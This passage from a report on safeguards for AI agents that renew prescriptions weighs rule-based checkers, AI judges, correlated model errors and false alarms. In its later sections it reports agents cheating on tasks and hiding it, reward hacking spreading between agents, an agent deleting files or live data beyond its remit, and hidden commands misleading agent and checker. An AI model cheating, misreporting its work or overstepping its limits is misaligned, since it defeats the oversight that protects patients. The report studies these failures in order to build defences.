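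The results may not carry over to a real hospital. The tasks were short, and each faulty run had exactly one planted fault, while real agents may make subtler mistakes or several at once. Of the 34 correct runs with medication orders, 32 were scripted. Fixed rules assigned each fault a level of potential harm, and no clinician reviewed these levels. Five of the six judges caught all 12 faults in the most dangerous group, but with so few faults, a judge's true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 22%. But all six judges date from 2025, and the best current models would probably do better.

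### Adding judges or adding rules

Combining all six judges raised the score only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. Combining judges with a rule-based checker worked much better. The checker alone caught 71% of the faults and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, but flagging a run whenever either one flagged it caught 97% (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%).

The formula for two independent checkers, used earlier for nurses, predicts almost the same result. The checker missed 29% of faults and the judges missed 13%. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 4% of faults (0.29 × 0.13), so together they would catch about 96%.

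The results for each type of fault show how the combination reached this figure.

| Planted fault | Number | Caught by checker | Caught by majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test not looked up | 38 | 100% | 95% |
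| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The judges caught all of the wrong codes, none of which the checker caught. The judges missed some orders that contradicted a test result, but the checker caught all of those. Misreported values were the only type of fault that sometimes got past both, so the 12 or so faults that the combination missed must all be of that type. The combination caught only about 80% of misreported values. The 97% therefore depends on the mix of faults that Ghafouri chose to plant, and the combination would miss a far larger share of faults from an agent that mostly misreported values.

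Rules and language models tend to miss different faults. A rule can reliably confirm that a lookup came before an order, but only if someone has thought to write it. A language model judge can recognise that an order is for the wrong test without a rule about it, but may overlook a missing step. Two judges are more likely to overlook the same fault than a rule and a judge are, because both judges rely on a language model's reading of the run.

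Different kinds of checks can miss the same faults. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, fixed rules caught 200 of 300 planted faults and a judge that checked each step caught 257. If their misses were independent, the two together would have caught about 95%. The results for each fault type imply that they caught 259, or 86%, only two more than the judge alone. Most of the faults that both missed were invented promises to the customer. The rules did not cover the text of the reply, and the judge rarely checked it. Multiplying overall miss rates can therefore hide a type of fault that every check misses.

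Ghafouri's 97% may also overstate the checker's accuracy, since the same researcher designed the checker and the faults. However, the checker found real problems in runs without planted faults, flagging nine of the 587 that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In those nine runs, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the test result that would justify the decision. The grader also accepted all 38 runs with a planted missing lookup.

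### When models make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two accurate models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong if the key is wrong.

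These shared errors make a panel of judges much less informative than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between the models' errors on 1,000 pairs was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

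effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

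A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. By the same formula, they amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

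Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (the critic of safety cases) found that programs written separately from the same specification often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found much the same with programs written by AI (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

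Choosing a judge from a different model family helps somewhat, but accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both will accept 4% + 5.8%, or 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%.

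These correlations are close to the ones Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between families. In their data, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Both methods read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, so the results may differ for written verdicts.

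Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from using different model families. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the model that produced the answer, and least when a model checked its own answers. Having one model check another's answers is closer to a judge reviewing an agent than having two models judge the same list of claims. If two candidate judges are equally accurate, the one from a different family than the agent is the better choice.

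Models were especially bad at checking their own answers about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about scans and other images, then asked each model in a new session whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

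Even when a model answered a question again without seeing its wrong first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. Their method picks a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, such as which side of the body a finding is on. The model then looks for that detail in a new session without seeing either answer. The method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, was only 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

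### A second review by a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that compared adding a review by a different model with repeating the review by the original one. The reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by that model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better one.

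GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the original model found in two, but it may just be better at finding errors. In the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than the original model, so a different model is not necessarily a useful reviewer.

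The mixed pair's reviews were not fully independent either. The original model found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. Independent reviewers with those detection rates would have found about 64% of the errors between them, but the pair found 56.7%.

Several other features of the experiment make the 14-point gain uncertain:

- The original model's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best set. Across all the pairings, mixed reviews found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and same-model reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.
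- A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The material was in Korean, but 20 of the original model's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its comments mentions the answer files, but this does not rule out access to them.

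The result is still compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that a different model can help, but it does not show that a hospital should choose a different model over a more accurate one.

### False alarms when faults are rare

About two-thirds of the runs in Ghafouri's experiment were faulty, whereas most actions in a working hospital should be correct. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, rising to 63% if one in 20 were faulty.

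These figures fit Gemma 3, which caught 85% of the faults and flagged about 2.6% of correct runs. In 10,000 runs with 100 faults, it would correctly flag 85 runs and wrongly flag about 257 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 25% of its 342 warnings would be real. The false-alarm rate is probably based on only five flagged runs out of 193 correct ones, so the share of real warnings could plausibly be from 13% to 50%.

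Three false alarms for each real fault may be acceptable if a person reviews the warnings, since she would check 342 runs instead of 10,000. But alert fatigue could lead her to dismiss some of the 85 real warnings along with the false ones. If a warning blocks the action automatically, the hospital delays 257 correct actions to stop 85 faulty ones, and those delays could be dangerous in an emergency.

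Other detectors also raise many false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that ranked a hijacked run above a normal one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from widely used safety monitors were for safe runs. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first would not solve this, because true and false alarms often had similar scores.

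A hospital that acts on a warning from either check also gets the false alarms of both. Ghafouri's experiment could not measure the checker's false alarms, because every correct run had to pass the checker to be included. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker and the judges each wrongly flagged 2.6% of correct runs, independently of each other. In 10,000 runs containing 100 faults, acting on either warning would catch 97 faults but raise about 508 false alarms, so only 16% of the warnings would be real. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate the false alarms but catch only about 61% of the faults.

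A judge's false-alarm rate also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was too strict when it checked coding work, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but more permissive with research reports. A hospital would therefore need to test a judge on the hospital's own tasks. It would also need many more correct runs than these studies used. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If the rate were that high and one run in 20 were faulty, only 55% of the judge's warnings would be real.

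If one run in 100 is faulty, a judge that catches 85% of faults needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its warnings to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the hospital would need about 3,000 correct runs without a false alarm.

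## Which pharmacy checks carry over to AI agents

Identity checks and dose limits carry over well to AI agents, because software can apply them before an agent's action takes effect. Checking a medicine by weight has no close equivalent for an order, which is only an entry in a record. Second checkers, sampling and staged release can help, but each depends on a condition that often doesn't hold for agents. Agents may also cheat to pass a check, which a dispensing robot can't do, although nurses who scan spare wristbands do something similar.

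### Seven checks and the conditions they need

| Check | Condition that made it work in dispensing | Does an agent's setting meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity interlock | The code is on the actual patient or package, and a mismatch blocks the next step | Yes, if software fixes the patient's identity and every action passes through the gate |
| Dose limit | Software works out the total dose in one unit and refuses anything above the maximum | Yes, for drugs with a clear maximum |
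| Physical measurement | The instrument measures the medicine itself, whatever the label states | Rarely, because an order has nothing to weigh |
| Override with review | Staff use it only in emergencies and for few drugs, and somebody reviews it promptly | Yes for routine renewals, if only people can override; doubtful in urgent care |
| Second checker | The checkers work separately and tend to miss different errors | Partly: rules and models differ, but two models often make the same mistakes |
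| Sampling | The sample is random, and the reviewer can recognise an error | Yes for measuring the error rate, no for stopping individual errors |
| Staged release | The system in use is the same as the system that built up the record | Only until somebody changes the model, its instructions or its tools |

An identity interlock can be stronger in a clinic's software than at the bedside. When a patient signs in to request a renewal, the software can attach her record number to everything the agent does, so the agent never chooses the patient and there is no wristband to copy. If the agent searches for a name instead, it may open the wrong record and pass every later check because the checks use that same record.

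A dose limit needs the unit as well as the number. The fixed rules in Ghafouri's test caught every tenfold dose error but only 30% of swapped units, the kind of mistake behind the UCSF overdose. For a renewal, the rule can be much tighter than a maximum, because the new dose should equal the old one. But that rule would let through an old dose that is now too high because the patient's kidneys have got worse.

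Physical measurement is the hardest check to copy. A scale can detect an underfilled bag even when the label is correct, but software can compare an agent's order only with other records. The nearest equivalent is a record that the agent can read but not change, such as a result entered by the laboratory's own system. Once the patient takes the drug, its effect can be measured. For example, a clotting test a week after a warfarin renewal doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. Like the oxygen monitor that Charlene Murphey lacked at Vanderbilt, the test can't prevent the mistake but may reveal it in time.

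Overrides are for emergencies, and a routine renewal can usually wait, so the agent doesn't need an override. A doctor with a separate login can issue the prescription herself, and the clinic can review those cases each day. Daily review would be a poor safeguard if the agent had overrides, because it could use hundreds before anybody looked. In urgent care, staff need a way to place an order without the agent, just as a ward needs a backup supply when its dispensing cabinet stops responding.

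Keeping a second checker separate is not enough. In the 2026 nursing trial, independent double checks found fewer errors than the formula predicted. Bhattarai and Vu add that if an AI agent and its checker read the same text, a hidden command in it can mislead both. A clinic can reduce this risk by giving the checker the proposed order and the relevant records but not the patient's free-text messages. The checker would then miss anything important that appeared only in a message, so a separate step would have to copy reported side effects into a fixed form.

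A judge is also less consistent than a rule. When Ghafouri had the judges re-evaluate a sample of runs, they gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. The agent should therefore not be able to resubmit a renewal unchanged after a judge rejects it.

Sampling is easier for agents than for pharmacies because nobody has to open drawers or count tablets. Software can also pick cases at random after the agent has finished, so the agent has no information about which ones a doctor will review. But a reviewer who sees only the information the agent had may approve the agent's mistakes, which is also a weakness of Utah's reviews.

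### Actions, inputs and updates

A dispensing robot can supply only what somebody has loaded into it, but an agent can do anything its tools permit, including things that nobody thought to forbid. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. A ban on deleting files would have made the task impossible, so somebody would have had to think of a narrower rule beforehand, such as allowing the agent to delete only files that nobody was using.

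Users complain about this sort of overreach more often than about cheating. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking (cheating to satisfy a test or score). It rated 121 reports (3.4%) as severe. The reports are unverified and the total number of agent runs is unknown, so, like a hospital's incident reports, they are useful for learning what can go wrong but not how often. Cheating may also be underreported, because users may notice a deleted file more easily than a cheat that passed its test.

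A clinic can restore much of the robot's advantage by giving the agent only the few tools it needs for renewals, but the clinic has less control over what the agent reads. A robot receives orders in a fixed format from the hospital's own system, while an agent may also read messages from patients and letters from other clinics. A prescription agent reads untrusted text, can see private data and can act outside its own system, a combination that Bhattarai and Vu argue is the most dangerous.

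Older software had a similar weakness, because a database could run text a user typed as if it were a command. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data through separate channels. Bhattarai and Vu propose something similar for agents. A trusted program outside the model tags each piece of text with its origin, and nothing in the text can change the tag. A gate could then accept a dose from the clinic's own record but not one that appears only in a forwarded letter. The tag shows only where the dose came from, so a doctor's genuine note with the wrong dose would still have a correct tag.

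Another difference is that AI companies may replace a model several times a year, whereas Medway's hospital trust in England kept its dispensing robot for 14 years. Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 renewals a month, doctors review a random 10% of them, and the clinic wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 reviewed renewals without a fault, which takes three months. If the company changes the model every three months, it will replace the model just as the clinic finishes collecting this evidence.

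The clinic could ask the company to keep the old version running for a while. It could then give both versions the same requests, act only on the old one's proposals, and have doctors examine the cases where the two disagree. It could also test each new version on a fixed set of planted faults, which takes hours instead of months. Neither method would reveal a mistake that both versions make and that no planted fault resembles. Fixed rules contain no model, so they work the same way after a model update, but the new model may propose something they don't cover.

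### Agents that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

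The choice of model therefore matters a lot, but a clinic can't treat these scores as forecasts. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If prescription renewals resembled that one scenario, the average would greatly understate the risk. Scores also differ sharply between related models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, in reports Gray Swan dated six days apart.

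*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that the institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a weak check.

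Cheating also makes a check's detection rate harder to interpret. The faults in Ghafouri's test came from a fixed list, not from an agent trying to pass the check. An agent that tries to pass will tend to produce faults that the check's rules miss, so a check that catches 71% of planted faults may catch a much smaller share of the agent's faults.

Catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The behavior carried over to a new problem,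 where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

These results suggest that a clinic with many agents should keep rejected proposals out of any notes the agents share. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating can therefore come in clusters, much as one mistake in loading a robot's container affects every dose from it, so 3,000 correct renewals from agents that share notes are weaker statistical evidence than the same number from agents that don't.

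Microsoft has proposed to deal with cheating by training its models on a code of conduct. Under the draft code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Any violation of the code counts as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The draft also forbids models to resist correction or shutdown. They may not hide their reasoning either (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment in September and plans to train its models on the code afterwards. The code should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

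The rule addresses a well-known cause of workarounds in hospitals, where checks can get in the way of the task. An agent that has learned only to finish its tasks has the same incentive as a busy nurse to bypass a check. Training that rewards an honest failure over a success achieved by breaking the rules should reduce that incentive, but trainers can penalise only the violations they detect. The code also cannot block a forbidden action as an interlock would, and Replit's agent deleted live data despite written orders to change nothing. A clinic using such a model would also need a person to take over requests when the agent correctly stops, because otherwise patients would go without their tablets.

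### Gates, signatures, track records and doubts

The case for fixed gates is strongest when somebody may be attacking the system. A gate that covers every action would hold even if the model cheated in most of its runs. But permitted actions can still do harm, and one of the most likely harms from a renewal agent is that it follows the rules and renews a drug that no longer suits the patient.

Human sign-off is most useful for that problem. A doctor can notice that something is missing from the record, call the patient, and answer to a licensing board for her decision. The most discouraging result on approval comes from testers who were clicking through many requests and refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A doctor who decides on a few difficult renewals a day is in a better position to catch faulty ones, though a clinic would still need to measure how many she catches.

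Utah's officials and Wisconsin's pharmacy regulator put more weight on a measured record. A record can reveal hazards that nobody listed, and it shows how well the rules, models and people work together. It is much less useful for rare but serious errors, because proving they are rare can take tens of thousands of reviews.

A safety case for an AI agent that renews prescriptions should not cite a dispensing robot's error rate. Utah's medical licensing board argues that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and a robot's 350,000 correct doses are not evidence of how well an agent makes that decision.

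The objection is less convincing against the checks themselves, because pharmacies designed most of them to catch mistakes by people. An agent is more like hospital staff than like the robot, since doctors choose their own actions and rely on information from others, and nurses sometimes work around rules. This comparison is also limited, because one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, while a fault in a model can affect every clinic that uses it on the same day. Pharmacy experience is therefore a good guide to which checks to build, but not to how often they will work on an agent.

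### Published safety cases for AI

The closest published example to a prescription agent concerns the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts and turned these into scenarios in which a decision would be unsafe. They then used records of past intensive care patients to compare the program's recommendations with what doctors had done.

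The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining it with penalties for unsafe decisions then made it safer without reducing its measured performance. This approach is a good model for a renewal agent because it starts from specific ways of harming a patient rather than average accuracy. But the comparison used old records, so no patient received the program's recommendations. Doctors may also have had reasons, missing from the records, for choices that seemed hazardous.

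Most templates for general AI models deal with much larger harms. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Most of the pharmacy's checks fit the argument from control. A form of the argument from inability can also apply to a renewal agent. Its model may be able to write a morphine prescription, but the agent can't issue one if the clinic gives it no tool that accepts controlled drugs.

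*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how a model could help an attacker, designs test tasks that represent those dangers, and argues from the model's poor results that the risk is acceptable. If a model cheats on such a test, it seems more capable than it is, which makes the developer more cautious. A clinic's safety case instead depends on the agent doing well, so cheating would make the agent seem safer than it is.

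*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument from control, using the example of an agent inside an AI company that might leak sensitive information. A separate team builds models that try to leak the information in a test environment, and the company measures how often its controls stop them. The argument works only if the team tries hard enough, the controls are at least as effective in real use as in the test, and the company makes cautious predictions from the results. A clinic could use the same approach to test how well its rules and judges stop an agent that is trying to get a bad renewal approved.

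### An illustrative safety case for prescription renewals

The clinic and numbers in the following example are fictional, except for the detection rates of 71% and 97%, which come from Ghafouri's simulated records.

- Claim: when adults at this clinic request renewals of 40 listed long-term medicines at an unchanged dose, fewer than one issued renewal in 1,000 is faulty.
- Argument: the agent can only read records, submit a renewal or refer the patient to a doctor. Fixed rules check every submission, AI judges review those that the rules allow, and a doctor decides on any that the judges flag.
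- Evidence: tests with planted faults, proof that only the gate has a login to the pharmacy's system, and a doctor's review of a random 10% of issued renewals.
- Outside the claim: new drugs, changes of dose, controlled drugs and urgent requests.

Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 requests and the agent makes a faulty proposal for 200 of them.

| Check | Faulty proposals stopped | Faulty proposals left |
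|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Fixed rules, which catch 71% | 142 | 58 |
| Rules and judges together, which catch 97% | 194 | 6 |
| The same, plus a doctor's review of 10% before issue | About 194.6 | About 5.4 |
| The same, plus a doctor's review of 10% after issue | 194 | 6 |

Six faults among about 9,800 issued renewals is roughly one in 1,600, which meets the target. At the lower end of Ghafouri's confidence interval, where the two checks catch 95%, ten faults would remain and the clinic would narrowly miss the target. The assumption of 200 faulty proposals may also be optimistic. In Ghafouri's 1,260 original agent runs, before she planted any faults, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. If 2,500 of the 10,000 proposals were faulty, 75 would get through. Newer agents would probably do better, and renewals are simpler than many of Ghafouri's tasks, but the clinic has to measure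 its own agent's fault rate.

A doctor who reviews the 10% sample before issue will stop an average of 0.6 of the six remaining faults, and there is a 53% chance that the sample will contain none of them. If she reviews it after issue, she can only call the patient and correct the mistake.

The sample is still worth the work because it shows when something has gone wrong. If the judges stopped working and 58 faults got through, the sample would contain about six of them, with only about a 0.2% chance of containing none. The sample is less useful for proving that the clinic has met its target. A sample of 980 renewals without a fault puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the fault rate, so the clinic would need three months of such samples to support its claim of one in 1,000.

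The calculation also assumes that the doctor never dismisses a real warning. The judges catch 52 faults beyond the 142 that the rules stop. If they also flag 2.6% of correct proposals, roughly the rate for Ghafouri's strongest judge, they will raise about 255 false alarms. Only about one in six of the warnings that reach the doctor will then be real. If alert fatigue leads her to dismiss one real warning in ten, about five more faults will get through, nearly doubling the total to 11.

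The safety case has to answer these and other defeaters or admit them.

| Defeater | Possible answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong or out of date | Obtain the usual doctor's record and ask the patient what she takes now | Open |
| The agent can reach the pharmacy without passing the gate | Give the pharmacy login only to the gate, and have an outsider test for other routes | Answered, if the tests confirm it |
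| Planted faults differ from the agent's real ones | Have doctors classify the real faults and plant similar ones | Partly answered |
| The agent learns to satisfy the checks without doing the task properly | Test it on the clinic's own tasks, and send repeated rejections to a person | Partly answered |
| The doctor dismisses real warnings | Add known faults to her queue as tests and measure how many she catches | Partly answered |
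| The company updates the model | Keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests | Answered only while the company agrees |
| Blocked renewals leave patients without medicine | Set a time limit for a doctor's decision and track missed doses | Partly answered |
| Nobody has thought of some hazard | Review complaints, harm reports and random cases | Open |

Wrong patient records are the most serious of these. Suppose 20 of the 200 faulty proposals are each based on a record that still lists a drug the patient's doctor has stopped. The rules and judges compare each proposal with that same record, so they will probably pass all 20. Even if they catch 97% of the other 180, about 25 faults will get through instead of six, and the clinic will miss its target by a wide margin.

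Improving the judges would not help with those 20, and the doctor might also miss them in her sample if she sees only the same record. The clinic needs other sources, such as the usual doctor's current list of medicines and the patient herself. If the two disagree, the gate can hold the renewal until a person finds out which is right.
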